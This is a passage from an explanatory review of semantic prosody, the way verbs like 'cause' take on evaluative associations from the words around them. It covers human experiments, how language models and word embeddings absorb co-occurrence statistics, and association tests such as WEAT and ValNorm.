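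"Ease" could be the most informative of the eight verbs because, like "alleviate", it usually appears near negative words but describes something good. If "ease" made people faster to recognise a snake as negative, their reactions would reflect the words that usually appear near the verb rather than the event it describes. If it made them faster with kittens instead, the other three verbs in its group must have produced the group's result. The published averages combine all four verbs, so they can't distinguish between these possibilities.

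Hauser and Schwarz considered whether participants might privately dislike words such as "cause" but hide it, as people sometimes hide prejudice. They thought this unlikely, since no social norm discourages people from rating an ordinary verb poorly. They took reverse causation more seriously. People may have used "cause" for unpleasant things because they already had unpleasant associations with the word, or the influence may run both ways. The experiments cannot settle the direction because they measured associations with existing words and did not change anyone's exposure to them.

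The priming results do help show whether readers need to reason about the writer. Someone who reads that a substance "causes" endocrination might think that the writer would have picked another verb for good news. In a priming task, the verb has an effect even though no writer is reporting anything, so an association can arise without such reasoning. But the association may not explain the answers about endocrination, because those participants had time to think about the choice of verb.

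Researchers could test the role of exposure by comparing people who have encountered a word in different contexts. Hauser and Schwarz point out that scientists may often see "cause" in less negative contexts, and that people who learn English as a second language have had different exposure to the word. If the company a word keeps affects people's judgments, "caused" should affect these groups differently from other readers.

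### Learning invented words from their contexts

A more direct test of causation is to invent words and control everything that people read about them. *How emotion is learned* (Snefjella, Lana and Kuperman, 2020) did this in five experiments. The study is also the closest human parallel to pretraining, because participants encountered the words only in text.

Each participant read 45 short passages, five for each of nine invented words such as "plurk" and "ceammy". Three of the words always appeared in pleasant passages, three in neutral ones and three in unpleasant ones. In one set of passages, people use an unfamiliar object to dig a hole. They are friends planting flowers in the pleasant version, people working on the grounds in the neutral one, and murderers who need to dispose of a body in the unpleasant one. All three versions end with the same sentence, which contains the invented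 word. The researchers rotated the words, so that "plurk" appeared in pleasant passages for some participants and unpleasant ones for others. Afterwards, participants rated how each word made them feel, from 1 to 9.

| Passages | Participants | After unpleasant passages | After neutral passages | After pleasant passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set, laboratory | 36 | 4.95 | 5.45 | 5.87 |
| First set, online | 113 | 5.04 | 5.53 | 5.77 |
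| Third set, online | 118 | 5.69 | 5.92 | 6.10 |

Five encounters with a word were enough to change how people rated it. With the first set of passages, words were rated 0.7 to 0.9 points higher on average after pleasant contexts than after unpleasant ones, and the effect reportedly lasted at least a week. The pleasant and unpleasant passages differed by about 3.6 points in pleasantness, so between a fifth and a quarter of the difference carried over to the words. In the third set, the passages differed by 4.6 points and only about a tenth carried over.

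The other two experiments, with 32 students in the laboratory and 104 people online, used a second set of passages and found essentially no transfer. The only significant difference was a third of a point, between unpleasant and neutral contexts online. Snefjella and colleagues had rewritten these passages to be easier to read, and suggest that readers rely less on emotional cues when a word's meaning is easier to work out in other ways. They also note that the contrast between pleasant and unpleasant passages was weaker in this set. This explanation is less persuasive, because the contrast was only about 0.4 points weaker than in the first set, and the third set had the strongest contrast but a smaller effect than the first. Their observation that the second set lacked very unpleasant passages fits the results better. Its unpleasant passages were rated 3.57 on average, compared with about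 2.45 in the other two sets.

These experiments show that context can change how people feel about a word, which the priming studies could not show. However, a reader who learns that murderers use a plurk to bury a body learns about the object as well as the word. The low rating may reflect the scene the object appeared in and not the unpleasant words around its name. To separate the two, an experiment could place an invented word for "cure" among the names of diseases and see whether people come to dislike the word.

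"Plurk" also differs from "cause" in that it acquired valence, since participants openly reported their feelings about it. English speakers still rate "cause" as neutral after meeting it many times near "damage" and "death", possibly because they can think of its definition, which favours neither good outcomes nor bad ones. A reader who has seen "plurk" five times has almost nothing but those contexts to base a rating on.

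The company a familiar word keeps does seem to have some effect, though. In earlier work, Snefjella and Kuperman calculated the average valence, or pleasantness, of the ten words surrounding each use of a word in a large corpus. People recognise words faster and learn them at a younger age when the surrounding words are more pleasant, even after accounting for each word's own pleasantness. This finding covers far more words than the nine pairs and eight verbs in Hauser and Schwarz's experiments, although recognising a word quickly is not a judgment.

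## How do patterns of co-occurrence enter a language model?

A language model encounters "cause" far more often in training than the participants in the last experiments encountered "plurk", and its parameters must encode whatever it learns from those encounters. Researchers understand this process best in word embeddings, which are simpler than today's language models.

### From counts to word embeddings

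A word embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, often a few hundred of them. Training adjusts the lists so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The method relies on the linguist Zellig Harris's distributional hypothesis that words in similar contexts have similar meanings.

One popular training method is skip-gram with negative sampling, part of the word2vec software. It gives each word two lists, one for when it is the word under study and one for when it is a neighbour. The algorithm goes through a corpus and collects real pairs of a word $w$ and a neighbour $c$. For each real pair it also makes $k$ fake ones, by keeping the word and drawing a neighbour at random. It then adjusts the lists to tell real pairs from fake ones, using only their dot product (multiply the two lists position by position and add up the results):

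$$P(\text{real}\mid w,c)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\vec w\cdot\vec c}}$$

In the invented corpus used earlier to explain PMI, "damage" occurred 50 times in the windows after "cause", where chance predicted 2. With $k=5$, the algorithm sees 50 real pairs of "cause" and "damage" and about 10 fake ones. Its best estimate that such a pair is real is therefore 50/60, which requires a dot product of $\ln(50/10)$, or about 1.61. Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, proved that the same holds for every pair:

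$$\vec w\cdot\vec c=\ln\frac{\text{observed}}{k\cdot\text{expected}}=\text{PMI}(w,c)-\ln k$$

The algorithm never calculates a PMI, but in the ideal solution, multiplying its two sets of lists gives a complete table of PMI values (in natural logarithms), each lowered by the same constant. Expressing a large table as the product of two smaller ones is called factorisation.

The proof assumes that the lists are long enough for every pair to have its own value. In practice they are much too short. Levy and Goldberg trained embeddings of 100 to 1,000 numbers on the English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 189,533 words, and the results missed the best possible score by 6 to 39 per cent. Training penalises errors on frequent pairs more heavily, so short lists should represent a common pairing such as "cause" and "damage" more accurately than a rare one.

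### Words that never meet

"Cause" and "pain" have a first-order co-occurrence, because they appear together. Two words have a second-order co-occurrence if they appear with the same other words, even if they never appear together. Suppose that three verbs never occur near one another and have these invented counts:

| Verb | pain | suffering | help | advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cause | 50 | 40 | 5 | 5 |
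| alleviate | 40 | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| provide | 5 | 5 | 50 | 40 |

The cosine similarity of two rows is 1 when their numbers are in the same proportions and 0 when the words share no neighbours. It is 4,050/4,150, or 0.98, for "cause" and "alleviate", and 900/4,150, or 0.22, for "cause" and "provide". An embedding trained on these counts alone would put "cause" and "alleviate" almost in the same place, so it would be no better than collocate valence at telling them apart.

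Adding columns can lower their similarity. If "medicine" occurred 60 times near "alleviate" and never near "cause", the similarity would drop to 0.71. The co-occurrence table for a real corpus has many thousands of columns, so an embedding can encode more than the average pleasantness of a word's neighbours.

The months of the year are an example of second-order co-occurrence. Inside language models, the representations of the twelve months form a circle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found the same circle in simple word embeddings trained on Wikipedia. They attributed it to how often two months occur together, which depends mainly on how far apart they are in the calendar. But the circle remained when they removed every sentence that mentions two months, because many other words vary with the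 season, so neighbouring months still appeared with similar words.

The months are not evaluative words, but if evaluative associations are spread over the vocabulary in a similar way, deleting the sentences in which "cause" precedes an unpleasant word might not remove its association with unpleasant things. The verb could still share other neighbours with words like "inflict".

### Predicting what follows "caused"

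*A Simple Language Model based on PMI Matrix Approximations* (2017) connects word embeddings with next-word prediction. The PMI result also holds when $c$ is the entire preceding text. The table then records how strongly each word is associated with each preceding text.

In an invented set of 100 training passages, "caused" precedes something clearly bad in 80 and something clearly good in 20. Training penalizes each prediction by $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the kind of word, good or bad, that came next.

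- A model that always gives good and bad equal chances has an average penalty of 0.69.
- A model that always expects something bad with a probability of 80 per cent has an average penalty of 0.50.
- Now suppose that 80 of the passages are accident reports, with 76 bad outcomes, and 20 describe celebrations, with 4. A model that adjusts its expectation to the kind of passage has an average penalty of 0.26.

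Training therefore rewards a model for learning both the prosody of "caused" and when that prosody fails. When the rest of the text gives few clues, the model has little to rely on but the average use of the word, much like the people who had to judge "endocrination".

Theory also gives some idea of the order in which a model learns. In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) studied an idealised model that is free to represent each context in whatever way helps it predict the next word. They found that training implicitly factorises a table of which words follow which contexts, and that the model learns the strongest distinctions first. In a toy language with sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is …", the strongest distinction was between plants and animals, followed by one between mammals and other animals. A model trained on ordinary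 text might also learn to distinguish good from bad early, but results from a toy language about organisms can't establish that.

This table records only whether a word ever follows a context, but prosody depends largely on how often it does. According to *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024), a model learns similar representations for contexts followed by similar sets of words, even if the frequencies differ, and another part of its output fits the frequencies. Many of the same words can follow "It caused" and "It produced". On this account, the model could represent the two openings similarly and still assign different probabilities to the words that follow.

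Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, worked out what happens early in the training of a transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to bring in information from earlier words. For a version that has only attention layers, they proved that the early weights are close to combinations of three statistics of the corpus:

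- how often one word directly follows another, as "damage" follows "caused";
- how similar two words are in what comes before them, which is a form of second-order co-occurrence;
- which words tend to appear anywhere earlier in the text, so that "caused" can become linked to "damage" even in "caused serious damage".

Weights learned from natural text closely matched the formulas, even after the early stage of training. The word associations that underlie semantic prosody are therefore among the first things such a model learns. Later training builds on these associations and can change how the model uses them.

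### How long do simple statistics matter?

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, followed this process in open models, whose saved versions from different points in training are public. They examined more than 1,400 saved versions of models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). For each version, they tried to predict the probability it gave to words in ordinary sentences, using three simple measures:

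- how common the word is;
- how often it follows the previous four words in a training corpus;
- how similar its embedding is to those of the words before it.

At their peak early in training, these measures accounted for between 86 and 98 per cent of the variation in the models' predictions. That share then fell, most of all in the largest models, but after the first few steps of training it never dropped below half. As training went on, the models moved from matching the frequencies of single words to matching those of longer sequences, and larger models moved further from the frequencies of short sequences.

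The third measure is the most relevant to prosody. Words similar to their context received higher probabilities even after the researchers accounted for word frequency and five-word sequences, and this effect lasted throughout training. In earlier experiments on BERT, a model that fills in missing words, putting "airplane" before "I want to become a …" similarly made "pilot" more likely. A model might also give higher probabilities to unpleasant words after "caused" in a sentence it has never seen. But the measure of similarity covers every kind of relatedness, and the researchers did not separate pleasant words from unpleasant ones.

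*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that averages over a corpus are enough to describe how the average representation of a word changes from layer to layer, and how a model changes early in training. An average over all uses of "cause" is close to what linguists mean by the word's semantic prosody. A model's processing of a particular sentence can differ from that average.

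### Frequency and facts

More precise evidence comes from studies of facts, because researchers can count how often the two parts of a fact occur together. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) does this for relations such as a country and its largest city. It mainly uses OLMo, a family of models with public training data, and counts two names as co-occurring when both appear in the same training sequence.

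"On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models" examines when a model represents a relation linearly, meaning that one fixed calculation takes it from any subject to the right answer. The researchers tested this by using the calculation to edit the model's representation of a subject, for example to make the model say that Miles Davis played the guitar instead of the trumpet. The share of successful edits correlated more strongly with how often subjects and answers occurred together (r = 0.82) than with how often the subjects (r = 0.66) or the answers (r = 0.59) occurred individually.

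The 7-billion-parameter OLMo consistently formed these linear representations once the pairs in a relation had occurred together about 1,000 times on average. The 1-billion-parameter version needed about 4,000 occurrences. Their timing during training did not matter. However, a model can answer correctly without representing a fact linearly. The larger OLMo named the right constellation for 84 per cent of stars, although only 44 per cent of the edits worked and each star and its constellation occurred together only 21 times on average.

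These results are about facts, and Merullo and colleagues deliberately left out looser associations. They give the example of "pilot", which models associate with men but which does not lead to the word "man" the way "France" leads to "Paris". Prosody is also a looser association, since "cause" goes with bad things in general and not with a single correct answer. We therefore can't use the thresholds to work out how many examples a model needs to learn a prosody.

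Frequency can also affect a model's choices. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil is much larger, but the training data mentions France about three times as often. The models, which had 163 million parameters and were trained for the experiment, first tended to choose whichever country they had seen more often. They then favoured a position in the question, such as the country named first, and finally chose the correct answer.

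When the researchers made countries appear about equally often in the ordinary text, the preference for frequent names became much weaker, which showed that this first habit came from the data. They also tested the next generation of OLMo models. At the earliest saved point in the training of the largest, which has 32 billion parameters, frequency was the best predictor of its choices in 15 of 18 versions of the task. In eight of those 15, the model had to pick the smaller item, for which the more frequent name is usually the wrong answer. The 13- and 32-billion-parameter models later learned to compare countries by area, but the two smaller models never did.

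A preference for frequent names depends on how often a name occurs, not on the words around it, so it is not prosody. The questions also have right answers, so a model that relies on frequency makes mistakes, which further training can correct if the data contain enough information. Even so, the small models remained more accurate when the right answer was the more frequently named country. By contrast, expecting bad things after "caused" is often a correct prediction, so training on more text would be less likely to remove that expectation.

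### Learning beyond co-occurrence

Co-occurrence explains less as training continues, at least in some tasks. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, trained models on transcripts of conversations with young children, which include notes about what was happening. They gave each word two unrelated codes, one for the notes and one for speech, so before training nothing linked a book in the scene to the word "book" in the conversation.

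The researchers then measured how much easier each of 100 common nouns was to predict in speech when the matching object was in the scene. They also checked how well the size of this effect matched the number of training passages containing both codes. In transformers and Mamba-2, a newer design, the match improved early in training and then declined, while the effect itself kept growing. In LSTMs, an older design, the effect followed co-occurrence more and more closely, but the networks hardly learned to use the scene.

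The decline may only mean that differences in the counts matter less once a model has seen every common noun often enough. The models could still depend on what they learned from co-occurrence. But the researchers also found a mechanism that does more than store counts. Some attention components carried information from the object in the scene to the point where the model was about to predict the word. Switching these off made the words harder to predict, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen components made almost no difference.

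This study is about connecting words with scenes and did not test evaluation. But if a model can refer back to a book that appeared earlier in its input, it may also be able to refer back to a wedding or a car crash before predicting what someone "caused". A word's usual collocates would then matter less in sentences with plenty of other information.

### Good and bad inside a model

Two studies looked directly at evaluation in static embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model assigns to words before it takes the rest of the sentence into account. Later layers turn these into contextualised embeddings, which differ from sentence to sentence. If a model stores information about which words usually occur near "cause" as part of the word's own representation, the static embedding is a natural place to look for this information.

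Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, sorted the 50,265 static embeddings of the language model RoBERTa-base into 200 groups by how close together they were. One group contained "incredible", "fantastic" and similar words of praise, another contained "horrible" and "disgusting", and a third contained past-tense verbs such as "destroyed", "arrested" and "attacked". The sorting was not perfect, as "excitement" was grouped with "frustration", "sadness" and "anxiety". These words have obvious meanings, so a model could group them correctly without having learned anything about the prosody of neutral words.

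Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, measured evaluation on 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and beautiful–ugly. For each scale, they took ten pairs of opposites, subtracted one word's embedding from the other's in each pair, and averaged the differences to get a direction. A word's score is its position along that direction. They compared the scores of 301 words in Google's Gemma 3 models with ratings from a survey of 1,750 Americans. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the scales. Llama and Qwen models gave similar but somewhat weaker results.

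The scales overlapped, as they had in Charles Osgood's work in the 1950s. Three underlying dimensions accounted for 40 to 55 per cent of the variation across the 28 scales, and the most important ran from bad to good. The overlap appears to be part of what the words mean to people, because a transformation that removed much of it reduced the match with human ratings by about a fifth.

Kozlowski and colleagues then tested whether the overlap affects a model's answers. When they moved the embedding of "winter" towards "beautiful", the model became more likely to answer that it associated winter more with "kind" than with "cruel". Across all the scales, the side effects were larger when two directions were more alike. For the most similar pairs, they averaged about 10 percentage points in the smallest model, which has 1 billion parameters. They were smaller in the models with 12 billion and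 27 billion parameters.

Of these experiments, this one is the most relevant to value judgments, because changing a word's position changed an evaluative answer. If frequent use alongside unfavourable words shifts the embedding of "cause" towards the bad end of one scale, the word could gain other unfavourable associations too. But the words weren't chosen for having a prosody that differed from their rated pleasantness, and the survey asked people about the words' own associations. A match with those ratings therefore can't show whether such use shifts a neutral word at all. The artificial shift was also large, at 35 per cent of the embedding's length, and the natural difference between "cause" and "produce" on the same scales could be much smaller. The Gemma models had already been post-trained, so the results don't show how much of the structure came from pretraining.

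## How do embedding-association tests compare with measures of prosody?

The best-known method for finding good and bad associations in word embeddings is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people sort words. Most people are quicker when flowers and pleasant words share one response, and insects and unpleasant words share another, than when the pairings are swapped. The WEAT measures the similarity between embeddings instead of speed. Embeddings and semantic prosody both depend on the contexts in which words appear, but the WEAT and measures of prosody can disagree about the same word.

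### How the test works

The researcher chooses two lists of target words, such as flowers ($X$) and insects ($Y$), and two lists of attribute words, such as pleasant ($A$) and unpleasant ($B$) ones. A target word's association is its average cosine similarity to the pleasant words minus its average similarity to the unpleasant words:

$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(\vec w,\vec a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(\vec w,\vec b)$$

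The effect size is the gap between the two target lists, divided by the standard deviation of the association across all the target words:

$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{SD}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), an early version of the work, gives the full word lists. The 25 pleasant words include "freedom", "rainbow" and "diploma", and the 25 unpleasant ones include "filth", "divorce" and "prison". The embeddings were trained on web text using GloVe, an algorithm that learns from counts of how often words occur together.

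| Comparison | Effect size in people | Effect size in embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| flowers / insects | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| musical instruments / weapons | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American / African American names | 1.17 | 1.41 |

In each row, the first group was closer to the pleasant words. The researchers also tested names from an experiment in which employers received nearly 5,000 résumés identical except for the name. Applicants with European American names were 50 per cent more likely to get an interview offer. Their names were also closer to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50 or 1.28, depending on the list of attribute words. None of these comparisons tests semantic prosody, because the results for names concern a group stereotype and most people openly prefer flowers to insects.

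The two columns of the table are not comparable, as Caliskan-Islam and colleagues warn. In people, the effect size depends on how much reaction times vary, while in an embedding it depends on how much scores vary between words. The embedding effect size has a maximum of 2. If every flower had one score and every insect another, the effect size would be 2 however small the gap between them, because the standard deviation would be half that gap. A value near 2 therefore means that the two lists' scores hardly overlap, but the scores could still be close together. According to *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024), Ethayarajh and colleagues proved in 2019 that the WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

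A large effect size could also be an artefact of how the embeddings are distributed, as *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) points out. To check for this, researchers use a permutation test. They pool the target words, split them at random into two new lists of equal size, and calculate the difference again. *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* (2020) describes 100,000 such reshuffles. The p-value is the share of reshuffles that give a larger difference than the real lists. A small p-value means that an arbitrary grouping of these words would rarely produce the result, but the test does not measure whether another sample of text would produce it too.

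### Scoring a single word

Semantic prosody belongs to one word at a time, so the single-word version of the test is easier to compare with collocate valence. It divides a word's association by the standard deviation of its similarities to all the attribute words:

$$d(w)=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(\vec w,\vec a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(\vec w,\vec b)}{\operatorname{SD}_{x\in A\cup B}\cos(\vec w,\vec x)}$$

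Suppose a verb has similarities of 0.10 and 0.20 to two pleasant words and 0.40 and 0.30 to two unpleasant ones. The averages are 0.15 and 0.35, so the difference is −0.20. Dividing this by the sample standard deviation of the four similarities, about 0.129, gives a score of about −1.55. The score would be the same if all four similarities were a tenth as large.

For a single word, the permutation test reshuffles the attribute words. Four attribute words can be split between two lists of two in six ways, and the real split gives the most negative score of the six. Chance would produce a score this low one time in six, so even a perfect separation isn't significant with such short lists. With 25 words in each list, there are more than 100 trillion possible splits, so the p-value can be much smaller.

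*ValNorm Quantifies Semantics to Reveal Consistent Valence Biases Across Languages* (Toney-Wails and Caliskan, 2020) uses the single-word test to measure valence. Its method, ValNorm, scores every word in a list that people have rated, then correlates the scores with the ratings. For 399 words rated by college students, the correlation was between 0.82 and 0.88 in seven sets of English embeddings. Across seven languages, it ranged from 0.73 in Turkish to 0.87 in English. Embeddings trained on English texts from separate decades between 1800 and 1990 had correlations of 0.75 to 0.82 with the same ratings, which date from 1986.

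The effect sizes for the stereotype associating men with science varied much more between the seven languages (a variance of 0.45) than those for flowers and insects (0.13) or instruments and weapons (0.09). In Polish, the result was the opposite of the stereotype. Toney-Wails and Caliskan found that most of the Polish science words were grammatically feminine, and the result moved towards the stereotype when they removed grammatical gender from the embeddings. A score can therefore reflect a property of the words that is unrelated to the association being tested.

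In ValNorm, as in Turney and Littman's test, a word whose prosody conflicts with its own valence counts as an error, but few of the 399 words are like this. *VAST* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) describes the 399 words as mostly very pleasant or very unpleasant. The high correlations are therefore good evidence that embeddings record obvious valence, but weak evidence about neutral words.

### From fixed to contextual embeddings

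Wolfe and Caliskan adapted ValNorm for contextual embeddings, which change with the sentence. They mainly studied GPT-2, a base model that OpenAI released in 2019, and placed each rated word in four kinds of sentence:

- a random sentence from the website Reddit;
- "This is …", which adds almost no meaning;
- a sentence that matches the word's rating, such as "It is very pleasant to think of …" for a very pleasant word;
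- a sentence that clashes with the rating.

In the eighth of the model's 12 layers, the correlation with human ratings was almost the same for the random, plain and clashing sentences. By layer 11, the surrounding words had begun to alter how pleasant the word seemed from its embedding. The correlation there was 0.77 for matching sentences, 0.76 for plain ones, 0.72 for random ones and 0.55 for clashing ones.

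In the top layer, the correlation for plain sentences fell to 0.32. Eight of the 768 numbers in each embedding were so large that they dominated the cosine similarity. Removing the eight strongest directions of variation raised the correlation to 0.76 and strengthened the biases in eight of ten WEAT comparisons. Those directions seemed to contain grammatical information that helps predict the next word. A weak result in an upper layer may therefore mean that other information is masking an association.

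GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its embedding for "caused" contains no information about the words that follow in the sentence. In the upper layers, though, the embedding increasingly serves to predict the next word, so its closeness to "damage" there might only reflect a prediction that "damage" comes next. Layer 8 would be better for measuring an association with the verb itself. Even there, Wolfe and Caliskan's method does not distinguish a word's senses.

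### Counting words or comparing embeddings

The methods for measuring prosody count the words near a node, while embedding-association tests compare patterns of use across the whole vocabulary. This leads to several practical differences:

| | Counts of nearby words | Embedding-association tests |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | first-order co-occurrence only | first-order and second-order co-occurrence together |
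| Meaning of a score | an average rating, or how many times likelier one kind of word is | a number of standard deviations, with no direct translation into counts |
| Sparse data | words that seldom meet give unreliable figures | synonyms can fill gaps, but rare words have unstable embeddings |
| Context | researchers can read the examples and separate senses or kinds of text | one score per word, unless the embeddings are contextual |
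| Significance | a confidence interval calculated from the counts | reshuffled word lists |

Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, proposed a metric of the first kind as a rival to the WEAT. It compares how strongly a set of words $C$ is associated with each of two other sets, $A$ and $B$:

$$\text{Bias}_{\text{PMI}}=\text{PMI}(A,C)-\text{PMI}(B,C)=\ln\frac{p(C\mid A)}{p(C\mid B)}$$

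In the English Wikipedia, the score of "nurse" was 1.32 when $A$ contained female words such as "she" and "daughter", and $B$ their male counterparts. "Nurse" was therefore $e^{1.32}$, or about 3.7, times as likely to appear near a female word as near a male one.

Although Valentini and colleagues applied the metric to gender, it would also suit near-synonyms with different prosodies. Suppose that unpleasant words fill 400 of the 10,000 positions after "caused" and 100 of the 10,000 positions after "produced". The ratio is 4 and its logarithm is 1.39. When the words in $C$ fill only a small share of the positions, the 95 per cent confidence interval is approximately

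$$1.39\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{400}+\frac{1}{100}}=1.39\pm0.22.$$

Unpleasant words would thus be between 3.2 and 5.0 times as common after "caused". With a tenth of the text and the same proportions, the range would widen to between 2 and 8 times. The formula assumes that occurrences are independent, but twenty mentions of damage in one accident report are not, so the real uncertainty would usually be larger.

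Counting word co-occurrences can work as well as using embeddings, at least for measuring gender associations. Valentini and colleagues compared occupations' scores with the actual share of women in each, and found a correlation of 0.69 for their PMI-based metric and 0.71 for both skip-gram and GloVe embeddings. For androgynous first names, the correlation was 0.78 for their metric and 0.75 for both kinds of embedding. The significance tests differed much more. A test that reshuffled the eight female and eight male words found only two occupations whose skip-gram scores differed significantly from zero, while the PMI-based test found significant scores for most occupations. The researchers attribute this to the short word lists.

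Counts are more transparent than embeddings, but they can miss patterns that embeddings detect. If a text often uses "cause" with "wreckage" but never with "damage", a count that uses a list containing only "damage" will miss the pattern, while an embedding may detect it because the two nouns appear in similar contexts. But an embedding can also place "cause" closer to unpleasant words that it never appears with. Counts measure prosody more directly, while embedding scores are more useful for studying what a system has learned from the text.

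### Eight verbs measured both ways

Hauser and Schwarz calculated collocate valence for the verbs in their priming experiments. They also compared the verbs' word2vec embeddings, trained on Google News, with those of 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words. A positive embedding score means the verbs were closer to the pleasant words.

| Verbs | Collocate valence | Embedding score |
|---|---|---|
| gain, guarantee, restore, provide | 6.10 | 0.51 |
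| cause, commit, ease, peddle | 3.90 | −0.31 |
| control verbs with the higher ratings | no marked prosody | 0.39 |
| control verbs with the lower ratings | no marked prosody | 0.28 |

Embedding-association tests and measures of prosody agree on the direction for both groups of prosodic verbs. The embedding score was −1.05 for "cause" and 0.44 for "restore". For "cause", at least, this is evidence that an embedding can capture a prosody that ratings do not show.

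A positive embedding score isn't enough to identify a verb with positive prosody, because the control verbs, which have no marked prosody, also had positive scores. This was true even of the control verbs with lower ratings, which Hauser and Schwarz call negative. The other control verbs scored 0.39, close to the 0.51 of the verbs with positive prosody, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlapped. A general tilt in the embeddings towards pleasant words doesn't explain these results, since a thousand randomly chosen words averaged 0.01.

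"Cause" may also account for most of the negative group's result. If the group's score of −0.31 is roughly the average of its four verbs, the other three would average only about −0.06. Collocate valence also varied more in the negative group, with a standard deviation of 1.09, compared with 0.16 among the verbs with positive prosody. "Ease" could be close to neutral in the embedding because it shares contexts with words for both comfort and pain, but the group averages are not enough to confirm this.

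### When rare words look unpleasant

A word's embedding also reflects how common the word is. Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, found that this can mislead when they tried to measure racial bias in 214 American metropolitan areas. They had 1.12 billion tweets, mostly from 2010 to 2014. They trained a word2vec model on equal samples from every area, then made a separate version for each area by training it further on 500,000 local tweets. They applied the WEAT to names and pleasant or unpleasant words in each version, repeated the process five times and averaged the results.

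The researchers then compared each area's anti-Black score with five other measures. The table gives the standardised coefficients without controls, with controls for characteristics such as poverty, education and population, and with a single control for how common Black names were relative to White names in the tweets.

| Regional measure | No controls | Standard controls | Control for name frequency |
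|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit Association Test scores | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Openly stated racial preference | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Racial resentment | −0.19 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23 | −0.18 | −0.08 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

All the coefficients in the first two columns were statistically significant, and none in the last column was. Three of the five had also run opposite to the expected direction, with more racial resentment in areas whose tweets had lower anti-Black scores.

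van Loon and colleagues explain this by a side effect of training. Embeddings tend to group frequent words together and rare words together, and positive words are more frequent than negative ones. Rare words therefore drift towards the negative words. Black names are rarer in tweets from areas where fewer Black people live, so the test gives those areas higher anti-Black scores whatever their residents write about Black people. The researchers conclude that name frequency explains all five relationships. This is convincing for implicit bias, where the coefficient fell from 0.23 to 0.06. It is less so for segregation, where the coefficient was −0.12 with either set of controls.

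The same artefact could affect studies of prosody. "Peddle" is much rarer than "provide", so its embedding might lie closer to unpleasant words partly for that reason. Frequency is unlikely to explain the score of "cause", a very common verb. Researchers who compare near-synonyms would still benefit from choosing pairs that are about equally common, or from including other words of the same frequency as controls.

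### Tracing a score to its documents

If an embedding absorbs an association from its training text, changing the text should change its association-test score. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2019), Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues tested this with New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007 and a collection of Simple English Wikipedia articles. They examined the association of men with science and women with the arts, and of musical instruments with pleasant words and weapons with unpleasant ones.

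Training a new embedding after removing each article in turn would take far too long, so the researchers estimated how each removal would change the co-occurrence table, then the embeddings of the test words, and finally the WEAT score. To check the estimates, they removed sets of articles and retrained GloVe. The estimates accounted for at least 98.5 per cent of the variation in the actual changes in the WEAT score.

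In the New York Times, the gender score started at 1.14, and removing the 0.07 per cent of articles that contributed most to it reversed its sign. The effect carried over to a different algorithm. Removing the 10,000 articles that mattered most for GloVe, less than 1 per cent of the total, lowered the score in word2vec from 1.35 to 0.11. The embeddings remained equally good at completing analogies. Removing targeted sets of articles made a significant difference in 38 of 40 cases, compared with 2 of 36 for random sets.

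These experiments give causal evidence that the corpus shapes the representation, since the researchers changed the text and measured the result. The effects of many influential articles were easy to interpret. Obituaries of male scientists and a list of new members of the Academy of Sciences strengthened the association between men and science, while an article on the obstacles facing women in astronomy weakened it.

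Some of the most influential articles contained synonyms of the test's science and arts words but not the words themselves, so a count of direct co-occurrences would overlook them. Brunet and colleagues compared their method with one that used positive PMI, which replaces negative PMI values with zero. In the Wikipedia collection, removing the ten articles that the PMI method selected reduced the gender score by 4 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for the ten that their own method selected. Counts may therefore describe the prosody of "cause" well but do poorly at identifying which documents gave its embedding a negative score.

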